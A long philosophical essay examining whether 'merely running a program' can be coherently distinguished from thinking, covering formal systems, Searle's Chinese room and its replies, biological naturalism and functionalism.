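# Whether the distinction between merely running a program and genuinely thinking is coherent

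## The question, and the dilemma it leads to

In the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, people often contrast thinking with merely running a program. On this view, a chess computer applies rules to symbols, while a person who plays chess thinks about the game. In a newer version of the contrast, machines that learn are said to only adjust themselves to data, which also falls short of thinking. The dispute is over what a thinking person has that "merely" and "only" imply the machine lacks.

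The opposite opinion dates back at least to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes wrote that "reasoning is but reckoning". In *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the philosophy of cognitive science, Haugeland (1981) treats that remark as the earliest expression of the computational view of thought, and notes that the view began to catch on only when electronic computers arrived.

Many people on both sides of the debate accept mechanism, the thesis that everything a human being does results from physical parts acting according to physical law. If mechanism is true, a brain is as much a physical device as a computer is, and it becomes hard to see why "merely" should apply to one and not the other. Whether there is a reason to treat them differently depends first on what a program is.

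### Games, tokens and rules

A program is a finite set of rules that determines a device's next step from its current state and the form of its symbols. Haugeland makes this idea precise by defining a formal system as a game in which someone moves tokens according to rules. To define such a game, you specify the tokens, the starting position, and the moves allowed in any given position.

His example is peg solitaire. The board has 33 holes in the shape of a cross, with a peg in every hole except the central one. The only legal move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the jumped peg. The player wins if the only peg left is in the centre.

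This simple game is self-contained, so the weather and the colour or price of the pegs make no difference to it. Its positions are perfectly definite, since a peg is either in a hole or not. A player can settle whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system with all these features digital, and he illustrates the advantage with poker. Suppose players bet with spoonfuls of coloured sand instead of chips, with blue worth a hundred, red ten and white one, and measure the sand to within 2 percent. In a bet of 613, the error on the six blue spoonfuls can be worth about four times as much as the three white spoonfuls together. With chips, the three white ones still count exactly. Long chains of steps need that kind of exactness, because small errors would otherwise grow from one step to the next.

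Another game looks quite different. It has two baskets, "start" and "finish", and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. At first, D4 is in the finish basket and all the others are in the start basket. The aim is to reverse this. A triad is three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters. A move switches every domino in a triad to the opposite basket. It is legal only if the middle domino and one of its neighbours in the triad are in the start basket and the other neighbour is in the finish basket.

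With the right set of dominoes, this is the peg game over again. Let the letters name the rows of the board and the numerals its columns, so that D4 is the central hole:

| Peg game | Domino game |
|---|---|
| A hole, such as D2 | The domino with that label |
| The hole has a peg in it | The domino is in the start basket |
| The hole is empty | The domino is in the finish basket |
| Jumping from D2 over D3 into D4 | Switching the triad D2, D3, D4 |
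| One peg left, in the centre | Only D4 in the start basket |

The first player has four possible opening jumps, and the second has four corresponding triads to choose from. Haugeland calls such systems formally equivalent. Each position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the two starting positions correspond, and whenever a move leads from one position to another in the first system, a move leads between their counterparts in the second. Wood and baskets are irrelevant to this equivalence. Haugeland remarks that one could play the peg game with helicopters, given a big enough board.

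The same program can run on different materials, which is part of why it is tempting to compare programs with minds. Functionalism, the thesis that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, similarly implies that what a mind is made of does not matter as long as the pattern of these relations is right.

The same indifference also makes people suspicious. Haugeland points out that high-school algebra is a formal system in exactly the sense that chess is. Its tokens are equations, and a player moves by writing down a new equation from old ones, following rules that depend only on their shape. Algebra happens to be about numbers, but a player could follow the rules without knowing that. Philosophers call the form of symbols and the rules for handling them syntax, and they call the meaning of the symbols semantics. A formal system, considered only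 as a formal system, has syntax but no semantics.

### From games to machines

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a physical device that moves the tokens of a formal system by itself, like a chess set that plays without players. The theoretical ancestor of all such devices is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It works on a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square, and its rules and current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

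Turing then proved that some of these machines are universal. A universal machine takes a coded description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary digital computer is a universal machine, which is why the same computer can play chess and do accounts. It also follows that one physical object can be several machines at once. The hardware imitates a second machine, on which a programmer builds a third. Haugeland therefore thinks it foolish to object that computers only shuffle ones and zeros, because they do that at one level of description and, just as really, play chess at another. Explaining what it takes for a physical object to run a given program at all, a relation known as implementation, is harder than this suggests.

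Fallibility does not distinguish a thinker from a program, though people often say that a program follows rigid rules and so cannot err or use judgment. A chess position offers some 30 or 35 legal moves, so looking only five full moves ahead would mean examining about a quadrillion possibilities. Programmers therefore write in rules of thumb that discard most options. If three remain at each stage, the same search covers 59,049 combinations, which a computer can easily handle, but the program will sometimes discard a brilliant move. It can thus apply its rules correctly and still blunder at chess, so whether it "makes mistakes" depends on which result one measures it against.

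A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetical operations with adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to answer, reason and act. Training changes the settings in response to the network's errors. This makes the whole a self-adjusting program, meaning one that changes its own rules or numerical settings in response to its inputs or errors. In ordinary use the settings usually stay fixed. The computer uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick often involves chance, but Haugeland sets aside that sort of randomness as making no difference to the point. A language model at work is a running program by the definition above, so the question about thinking is the same for it as for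 a chess computer, although what the model can do is very different.

### Three claims that people run together

"We are machines too" is the usual reply to anyone who denies that computers think. It can mean at least three things:

- Human beings are mechanisms.
- A program could simulate a human being, that is, reproduce what a person does to some chosen accuracy.
- Thinking consists in running a program of the right kind. This is computationalism.

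In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher John Searle complained that writers often treat whether the brain is a physical mechanism and whether it is a digital computer as the same question. He argued that this bullies readers by making anyone who doubts that the brain is a computer seem committed to believing in immaterial souls.

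The stomach shows that the first claim does not entail the third. It is a mechanism that breaks food down with acid, enzymes and muscle, and a full account of how it does so need not mention symbols or rules for handling them. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) distinguishes mechanisms that compute, such as digital computers, from mechanisms that do not, such as stomachs. We have to study brains to find out which kind they are.

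Some people have inferred computationalism from mechanism partly because they misread the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis says that a function is computable in the intuitive sense (someone could work out its values by following a definite procedure) if and only if some Turing machine computes it. It therefore applies to a process only after one has shown that the process is a computation. The philosopher Jack Copeland called the inference from mechanism and this thesis to computationalism the "Church–Turing fallacy", and Piccinini finds it in the work of respected philosophers. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any "rule-governed" function from inputs to outputs. This is false on a natural reading. The function that takes a program and its input and returns whether the program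 will ever stop is systematic, but Turing proved that no Turing machine computes it.

A bolder thesis is that every physical system produces only Turing-computable results. Piccinini doubts this, since genuinely random processes are an exception. Even if it were true, it would apply to stomachs as well as brains, so it could not identify what is special about thinking, which computationalism was meant to explain.

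The second claim, about simulation, is less secure than people tend to assume. Searle accepts it because a computer can simulate anything that one can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. Piccinini points out that the claim is trivially true if the simulation may be as inaccurate as you like. Under a stricter standard it is hard to assess, because a chaotic system soon drifts away from any computed approximation of it, and for a system governed by chance a computer can at best give the possible courses, not the actual one. Haugeland also doubts the claim on practical grounds, because simulation needs a fairly compact description of what matters, and nobody has such a description of a laboratory rat full of odd chemicals. These objections don't show that simulating a person is impossible, but they do show that the claim needs its own evidence, which mechanism does not supply.

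Even a perfect simulation would leave the third claim open. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, imagines a program that simulates a stomach digesting pizza. Running the program would not digest any actual pizza. He accepts that human beings are machines and that brains can be simulated at some levels of description, but points out that it does not follow that thinking is the same as manipulating symbols.

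Some activities do survive simulation, however. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), Hauser and Rapaport debated whether a calculator thinks, and Hauser described a laptop that emulates the calculator, computing the same functions by the same procedure. It would be odd to say that the calculator adds but the laptop only simulates adding. The pizza example therefore blocks the inference from simulating an activity to performing it, but it does not establish that thinking is more like digestion than like addition. Much of the later dispute is about which it resembles more.

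### The dilemma

Someone who grants mechanism and still denies that programs think needs to say what programs lack. In what Haugeland calls the "hollow shell" strategy, the critic argues that a machine does not really understand, no matter how well it performs, because it lacks some X, just as a drink made from coal tar would not be wine, however it tasted. Haugeland distinguishes this from the "poor substitute" strategy, which holds that programs will never perform that well. He thought the second strategy more likely to succeed, but it is a prediction about performance, and it could turn out true or false without settling what thinking is. The success of the hollow shell strategy depends on its X. A mark of thinking is any feature that someone proposes as what separates thinking from merely running a program.

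Under Hauser's rule, such a mark is unacceptable if applying it consistently implies that people do not think, or that we cannot tell whether they do, in cases where we take ourselves to know perfectly well that they do. Applying the mark to machines but not to people would beg the question. If we add mechanism to this rule, we get the following argument.

1. If thinking differs from merely running a program, there is some mark of thinking, M, which human beings have and which machines that only run programs lack.
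2. Human beings are mechanisms.
3. Either M is incompatible with being a mechanism or it is compatible with it.
4. If M is incompatible with being a mechanism, human beings lack M as well (by 2). This contradicts 1, and the distinction collapses.
5. If M is compatible with being a mechanism, then either a machine could have M, or nothing observable shows who has it.
6. If a machine could have M, then M does not separate people from machines. If nothing observable shows who has M, nobody can use M to decide a case. Either way the distinction seems useless.
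7. So the distinction either collapses or seems useless.

Hauser's own candidates show how each branch works. One is autonomy, in the strong sense of a will that physical causes do not determine. If mechanism is true, it is doubtful that anyone has such a will, and our claim to think should not depend on such a contested doctrine. Another is consciousness, understood as there being something it is like to be the thinker. I may be sure that I am conscious, but I can no more check whether my neighbour is than whether my calculator is. Unity, the possession of many connected abilities that can be used in various situations, can be observed, and a calculator lacks it. But a programmable computer is flexible too, so a machine could have unity. The remaining traditional candidate is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Hauser thinks it fails for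 the same reason as consciousness unless its defenders can name some public sign of it.

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to fault if one accepts mechanism. The argument is weak in steps 5 and 6, where the word "machine" is ambiguous. If it means any physical mechanism, then a machine could have M, since human beings are machines in that sense and already have it. But this does not undermine the distinction, because the contrast was with machines that *only run programs*. If "machine" means one of those, then step 5 lacks an argument it needs.

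Digestion illustrates the gap. Let M be the breaking down of food. People have M, and a computer that only runs a digestion program lacks it. A mechanism can have M, and an engineer might well build an artificial stomach that does. Yet the distinction between digesting and simulating digestion is coherent, and it is useful because simulated digestion doesn't nourish anyone.

The defender of the dilemma can reply that we can see whether the pizza is gone, but most of what we can observe of thinking is what the thinker says and does. The hollow shell strategy concedes in advance that the machine might match all of that. The dilemma then depends on the second half of step 5, the claim that nothing observable would show who has M. Whether that claim is true depends on the mark. Anyone who proposes one therefore has to explain why running a program would not be enough to produce it, and how we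 could find out that it was missing.

### Three ways for a distinction to fail

The complaint that a distinction collapses is about coherence in the strict sense, while the complaint that it is useless is not. Grice and Strawson (1956) sorted such complaints in *In Defense of a Dogma*, which defends the distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true by fact against the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In their view, a distinction that is not sharp, or whose terms are ambiguous, should be clarified rather than rejected. Calling a distinction useless rejects it but still acknowledges that it exists. Calling it illusory is a much stronger charge and needs much more argument. For the contrast between thinking and running a program, it helps to separate three kinds of failure.

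A distinction can contradict itself. For example, the claims that people think, that no mechanism thinks, and that people are mechanisms cannot all be true. Any two of them are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction.

The distinction can also be consistent but put cases on the wrong side. If we hold that people are mechanisms and that no mechanism thinks, then nobody has ever thought anything. These two views don't contradict each other, but together they class every human being as unthinking, which is not what people meant the distinction to do. A criterion for thinking so weak that thermostats meet it has the opposite defect.

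Finally, a distinction can be consistent and correctly placed even if no prediction, explanation, or decision about how to treat anything depends on it. In Step 6 of the dilemma, the only objection is that nothing depends on the distinction between merely running a program and genuinely thinking. So the second horn, even if sound, does not show that the distinction is incoherent, because a difference that nobody could detect might still be real.

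Grice and Strawson also offer a test for whether a pair of terms marks any distinction at all. It is enough that people generally apply the terms to the same cases and that their agreement extends to new cases. The contrast between running a program and thinking does fairly well on this test when applied to spreadsheets and neighbours. Speakers do not agree about language models, which are a new case, but this might only mean that the line is blurred there. Grice and Strawson also allow that a mistaken theory, if it is attractive enough, can get people to agree in applying a term even though the feature they believe they are tracking does not exist. In that case, people's agreement would show that a spreadsheet and a neighbour differ in some way, which nobody doubts, but not that the difference is between running a program and thinking.

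### Five ways out

Each of the main answers to the dilemma gives up a different part of it.

- Human beings are machines that think, but not by running a program, which is the position of Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, where he holds that only a machine could think and that no program is enough by itself.
- Thinking is running a program of the right kind, so the line runs between some programs and others, and its defenders have to explain how steps fixed by the form of symbols can respect what the symbols mean.
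- There is no sharp line, only more and less of the various abilities that we group under the word "thinking".
- Human beings are not mechanisms, or not when they think, so they can have a mark that no mechanism has.
- Reasons and causes belong to two descriptions of one process, so a step of thought can have a complete physical cause and still be one that a person takes because the evidence supports it.

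## The view that no program is enough for thought

John Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He does not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind. He presents a thought experiment against strong AI in his 1980 paper, and sets out the reasoning behind the experiment as premises and conclusions in his 1984 lecture *Can Computers Think?*

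### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although the story leaves that out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a store of common knowledge about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine understood the story.

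To test this, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, not even enough to tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, they call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "the program", and the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

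The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. He knows what the English words mean, but with the Chinese he only matches shapes. He has the whole program for Chinese, so the program cannot supply understanding. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

In 1980 no program could converse like this. As late as 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's argument because it assumed such a program, which he thought close to science fiction. Language models have largely removed that objection. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, and a person with enough paper and several lifetimes could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing the language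 of the text. His argument also allows for degrees of understanding. He reads French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he says that his understanding of Chinese, like the computer's, is zero.

### The argument in premises

The 1984 lecture has four premises:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
3. A program's formal, or syntactic, structure defines it completely.
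4. Minds have semantic contents, since thoughts are about things.

Searle concludes from the premises about syntax, programs and contents that no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind. Since brains cause minds, they can't do it solely by running a program. Anything else that caused minds, including an artificial thinker, would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and running a program would not be enough to provide them.

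The words "by itself" and "solely" in these conclusions leave open the possibility that a brain runs a program, and even that it has to, as long as it also does something more. In 1980 Searle said nobody had given any reason to believe this, but admitted he had not shown it to be false.

Few people would dispute that thoughts are about things, and the premise that programs are syntactic is close to a definition. The argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which Searle calls a conceptual truth. This is hard to deny for marks on paper, but a running computer is a physical device in which some events cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

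Searle replies that a program, unlike a recipe, does not specify its ingredients. The same program can run on a network of water pipes, or with a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If some of these devices understand nothing, any understanding in the others must come from their materials and not from the program. But all of them share one physical feature, the pattern in which their states cause one another. If that pattern were enough for meaning, every one of them would understand, including the pipes. Searle finds this absurd, but a computationalist may accept it. The premise that syntax is not enough for meaning is therefore in dispute when applied to running machines, and Searle needs the Chinese room to support it.

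### How Searle meets the dilemma

Searle splits the question of whether a machine could think into several. Human bodies are machines in one sense, so in that sense some machines obviously think. An artefact could think too, because if engineers copied a human being molecule for molecule, they would presumably copy the mind as well. He says a digital computer could also think, in a trivial sense, because one can describe anything, even a pen lying on a desk, as running some program, which makes brains digital computers too. (This claim about what it takes to run a program is controversial.) He denies only that something could think *solely because* it runs the right program.

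Searle holds that intentionality is what distinguishes thinking, and that some physical systems have the causal power to produce it. Human beings can be mechanisms and still have intentionality, just as they can be mechanisms and still digest food, and an engineer might one day build another machine that has it. So far Searle escapes the dilemma, but it is possible that nothing observable would show which machines have intentionality.

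### Simulation and duplication

Nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet, or a simulation of a warehouse fire to burn down the warehouse. Searle asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thinks love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than arithmetic, though people sometimes suppose they would be especially hard. A programmer can make a machine print "I love Sally" as easily as "9", and in Searle's view neither output means anything to the machine.

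Searle illustrated the point with thirst in a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. Angiotensin acts on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and triggers neuron firings that are a large part of the cause of thirst. A program could reproduce the formal pattern of these events and print a request for a drink. Searle then imagines running the program on a computer built from millions of old beer cans, driven by levers and windmills. Each neuron firing corresponds to one can banging into another, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Anyone who holds that minds are programs has to say that this machine *must* be thirsty, not just that it might be.

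The beer cans make strong AI look silly, but thirst is a favourable example for Searle because it is so closely tied to a body that needs water. Adding is different, as Hauser's laptop example showed. Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the system is organised. By this test, simulated addition is real addition, but a simulated storm is not a real storm. One of Searle's own examples, the flow of money in the British economy, is awkward for him. An economist's model moves no money, but a bank's computer does when it changes customers' balances. The two might perform much the same calculations, but they are connected to different things.

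Searle argues that a simulation of thinking is no more thinking than a simulated storm is a storm. A program handles symbols only by their shape, he says, whereas the belief that it is raining has a content, which the weather can make true or false. Functionalists agree that a belief is not a shape. They think it is a role, which may well depend on organisation alone. If it does, simulating thinking would be thinking, just as simulating addition is adding.

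### The systems and virtual-mind replies

Defenders of the systems reply grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols understands. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head. The man still does not know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle argues that since the system is now part of the man, it can't understand Chinese if he doesn't.

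That does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Copeland's example is a module in the brain that solves the equations needed for catching a cricket ball, which few cricketers could solve themselves. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the program to a case of multiple personality, in which one mind does not know what the other knows. Searle considered a version of this idea and objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and his critics are asking whether anything else in him knows more.

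Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, objected that nobody could memorise what might be billions of pages of symbols. Searle agreed but called this irrelevant. It doesn't affect the logic of Searle's argument, but it is a reason to be careful with intuitions about what such a person would understand, since nobody has ever met anyone remotely like that.

Searle argues more convincingly when he asks why we should believe there is a second understander. The only reason he sees is that the system gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough. So the systems reply shows that the man's failure to understand doesn't prove that no understanding is present, but it gives no independent reason to think that any is.

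According to the virtual-mind reply, the running program creates a new agent that understands. This agent is distinct from both the man and the whole apparatus, much as the characters a video game console creates are distinct from the console. Cole argues for this from the program's answers. If people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not reflect Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, reporting different memories and denying that it knows any Chinese. Cole reasons that two speakers with incompatible traits could not both be Searle, so if they have minds, their minds are distinct from his.

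Searle's closest answer is the one he gave about subsystems, that the room contains nothing but the matching of shapes. The philosopher Tim Maudlin judged this inadequate. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle, finding it very implausible that a disembodied understanding should accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. Cole's argument supports only a conditional conclusion, that *if* running the program creates understanding, the understanding belongs to someone other than the operator. Characters in novels also have traits that differ from their authors', and nobody infers from this that they have minds.

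### The robot and brain-simulator replies

Defenders of the robot reply suggest that the man in the room may be unable to learn what "hamburger" means because he never comes across one. They therefore put the computer in a body with cameras, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle first points out that they thereby concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot's skull. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he just receives another symbol he doesn't understand.

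If the robot understands because of its connections with the world, then the program is not sufficient by itself, and Searle's conclusion, taken literally, is correct. But he also says that the connections are irrelevant unless some mind represents them. We probably don't meet this condition ourselves, since a child learns what a dog is without knowing anything about her optic nerves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning. In 1980 another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that a little man in the robot's head may just be the wrong kind of causal link, which wouldn't show that every kind is wrong. Whether the right kind would give symbols their meaning depends on what meaning is, and Searle's critics disagree about that.

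The brain-simulator reply changes the program to one that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese symbols come out at the end, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He says the program simulates the wrong thing because it captures the formal sequence of firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

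This example now depends on our sense that plumbing can't understand anything, rather than on the man's ignorance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a different kind of evidence. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. They also pointed out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. Copeland found a mistake in the logic. Searle rightly insists that a simulation may lack the properties of what it simulates, so if a man simulates a neural network and doesn't understand Chinese, we cannot infer that the network doesn't understand it either.

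Haugeland put a harder case to Searle. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon in her head stimulates each one at exactly the right moment, so her brain carries on as before. Searle said that she still understands, because the demon restores her brain's causal powers. Hofstadter thought this answer amounted to accepting the systems reply. Searle denied it, since defenders of that reply think a system of any material could understand, while he was talking about a brain. He is right that the two positions differ. But he judges whether the woman understands by the material of her brain and disregards the demon's ignorance, so an operator's ignorance cannot in general be proof that nobody understands.

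### Which causal powers?

Searle doesn't claim to know which of the brain's causal powers produce thought. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. His comparisons do little to narrow down the answer. A diesel engine that drives a car as fast as his petrol engine needs at least as much power, but it burns a different fuel. Martians with only green slime in their heads could have minds if the slime did what brains do. He doesn't rule out in advance that the electrical properties of an ordinary computer might reproduce some of the relevant powers. "Powers equal to the brain's" therefore just means the power to cause minds, so the claim that whatever causes minds must have such powers is true but tells us almost nothing.

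Not knowing the mechanism is not a serious fault, since people knew that yeast made dough rise long before they knew why. The greater difficulty is how anyone could tell that a thing has the right powers. When critics objected that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He added that cognitive scientists can take minds for granted, as physicists take physical objects for granted. This may be reasonable for people, but it doesn't help with slime or silicon, where we are trying to find out whether there is a mind.

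Elsewhere he does explain why we credit dogs with minds. We can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and they are made of stuff like ours. The Martians are not, yet he supposes that we could conclude that they have minds, presumably from what they do. He grants that we would also find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person. But he thinks that if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would change our view and regard it as an ingenious dummy.

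So the test seems to be whether someone can explain the behaviour without mentioning meaning. But if mechanism is true, a complete account of a Chinese speaker's neurons would explain every sound she makes without mentioning meaning either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the Chinese room argument to brains in this way, observing that they work by adjusting concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Searle can reply that an account of the neurons describes the processes that cause understanding, whereas an account of the program does not. That might be true, but to use it as a test, one would already have to know which processes cause understanding. Without that knowledge, the test counts against people as much as robots, and Hauser's rule excludes any test with that result.

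The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the problem by imagining that surgeons replace the cells of your brain, one at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you say, but you would go on talking as before, so no listener could notice the change and you could not report it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. If a creature that merely processed information could do everything that a creature with understanding does, selection could not favour understanding, and it is hard to see why understanding evolved. But understanding might be how our ancestors' brains produced useful behaviour, even if other mechanisms could have produced it too. A petrol engine still moves a car even if a diesel engine could have moved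 it equally fast. This reply explains how understanding could have evolved, but a biologist still could not tell from the behaviour which mechanism produced it.

### Consciousness as a condition of thought

In later work Searle said more about what the man in the room lacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote in 1992 that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground". He distinguished original meaning, which a state has in its own right, from derived meaning, which someone gives it by interpreting it, as readers do with ink on a page. He held that only a state that is at least potentially conscious can have original meaning. Ordinary beliefs qualify even when the person isn't thinking about them. A sleeping geographer, for example, still believes that Paris is in France because she could bring it to mind.

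The requirement makes Searle's position more definite by partly specifying what he thinks brains produce and programs don't. It also explains why he always asks how things are for the man in the room. On the resulting view, which he calls biological naturalism, consciousness is a biological phenomenon that is caused by brain processes and is itself a feature of the brain.

Tying understanding to consciousness creates difficulties for Searle. His 1980 argument was about understanding, and none of its premises concern experience, so he needs a separate argument that understanding requires consciousness. Thinking also becomes harder to detect. On this view, a being that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences would understand nothing, and nobody could tell it from someone who did. Finally, some processes in our own brains, such as the calculations behind catching a ball, could never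 become conscious. If these are not mental, much of what makes human thinking possible is no more mental than a running program.

What someone consciously experiences can also seem to differ from what he understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears "what is the sum of 5 and 7" and correctly answers 12, but whose conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If his experience determines what he understood, he misunderstood a question that he answered correctly. If he did understand the question, his experience didn't determine what he understood. Searle could reply that such a case is impossible, or that consciousness is necessary for understanding but doesn't determine its content. The second reply means that something other than the experience has to give a thought its content.

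### Recent defences of biological conditions

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends a view that he calls biological naturalism, as Searle called his, but that has a narrower subject. Seth holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He defines a conscious system as one that there is something it is like to be, and he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which is a matter of what a system can do. He argues that people confuse the two because humans have both and regard themselves as special, so a machine that uses language well seems conscious to them.

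Part of Seth's case concerns the limits of computation. A Turing machine's steps have an order, but it makes no difference how long each one takes. Brains contain continuous electromagnetic fields, drifting chemicals and finely timed events, and some of what brains do may depend on these in ways that a digital computer can only approximate. So consciousness *might* not be computational. The 2026 paper *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but points out that this alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living things. Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely along current lines, though he doesn't claim to have proved them impossible. He finds them more plausible the more closely machines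 resemble brains or living things.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a role from what realises it. Fragility, for example, is a role, the disposition to break when struck, and a glass's molecular structure realises it. Functionalists assume that if a machine has the right roles, what realises them does not matter. Block doubts that they are entitled to assume this about consciousness. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes his side of the dispute as the view that consciousness may depend on biological or "subcomputational" mechanisms beneath the computations. A blog post, *Does consciousness require biology?*, asks which mechanism he has in mind, and why processes below one level of computation should not count as computations too. Searle can likewise be asked which causal powers he means. These questions do not undermine Block's more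 modest point that nobody has shown the realiser to be irrelevant.

Seth and Block are arguing about consciousness, not thought. Their views imply that digital computers cannot think only if one adds Searle's premise that thought requires at least the potential for consciousness. Seth does not supply that premise, and he allows that some aspects of mind may be computational even if consciousness is not. Someone who counts working out whether the man ate his hamburger as thinking, whether or not it feels like anything, can accept everything Seth and Block say about consciousness and still hold that a program can think.

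## The view that thinking is running the right kind of program

Searle attacked the view that running the right program is enough for thought, and that people think because their brains run such a program. This view combines functionalism, a theory of what mental states are, with an idea about reasoning that goes back to Hobbes.

### Reckoning and roles

Hobbes used "reckoning" to mean adding and subtracting, which he thought people do with the names that mark their thoughts. So he already saw reasoning as handling symbols, but he had no machine to show how it might work. By the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had the Turing machine. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, attributes to Putnam's 1967 work the simplest version of functionalism, which identifies mental states with the states of a Turing machine.

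A ticket machine shows what kind of state this is. Suppose a ticket costs two coins and the machine has a refund button:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a coin | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a ticket, go to state 1 |
| Someone presses "refund" | Give nothing, stay in state 1 | Return the coin, go to state 1 |

This is a machine table. State 2 is whatever state leads the machine to give a ticket for the next coin, or to return a coin if someone asks for a refund. The table doesn't specify what state 2 is made of, so it might be a raised lever in one machine and an electric charge in another. Functionalists think mental states are like this, though the table for a person would be far larger. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries tend to cause and that tends to make people wince and want it to stop.

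Behaviourists had already tried to define mental states by what people are disposed to do. But what people do depends on the rest of their minds, an objection that Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* credits to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. For example, someone who wants an ice cream cone won't take the one in front of her if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Functionalists therefore define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, just as the ticket machine's table includes the move from one state to the other.

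Putnam's main argument for functionalism was that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisation. If pain were one particular chemical state of the brain, an octopus could be in pain only if its brain could be in that state too, which seems unlikely. Multiple realisation is compatible with mechanism, given the distinction Block and Fodor drew in 1972 between types and tokens. Each particular pain (a token) may be a physical event even if pain in general (the type) is not any single kind of physical event. Olson's *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares the functionalist's idea of thinking to timekeeping. Anything can keep time if it changes at regular intervals and keeps count of them, whether it uses gears, sand, water or electronics.

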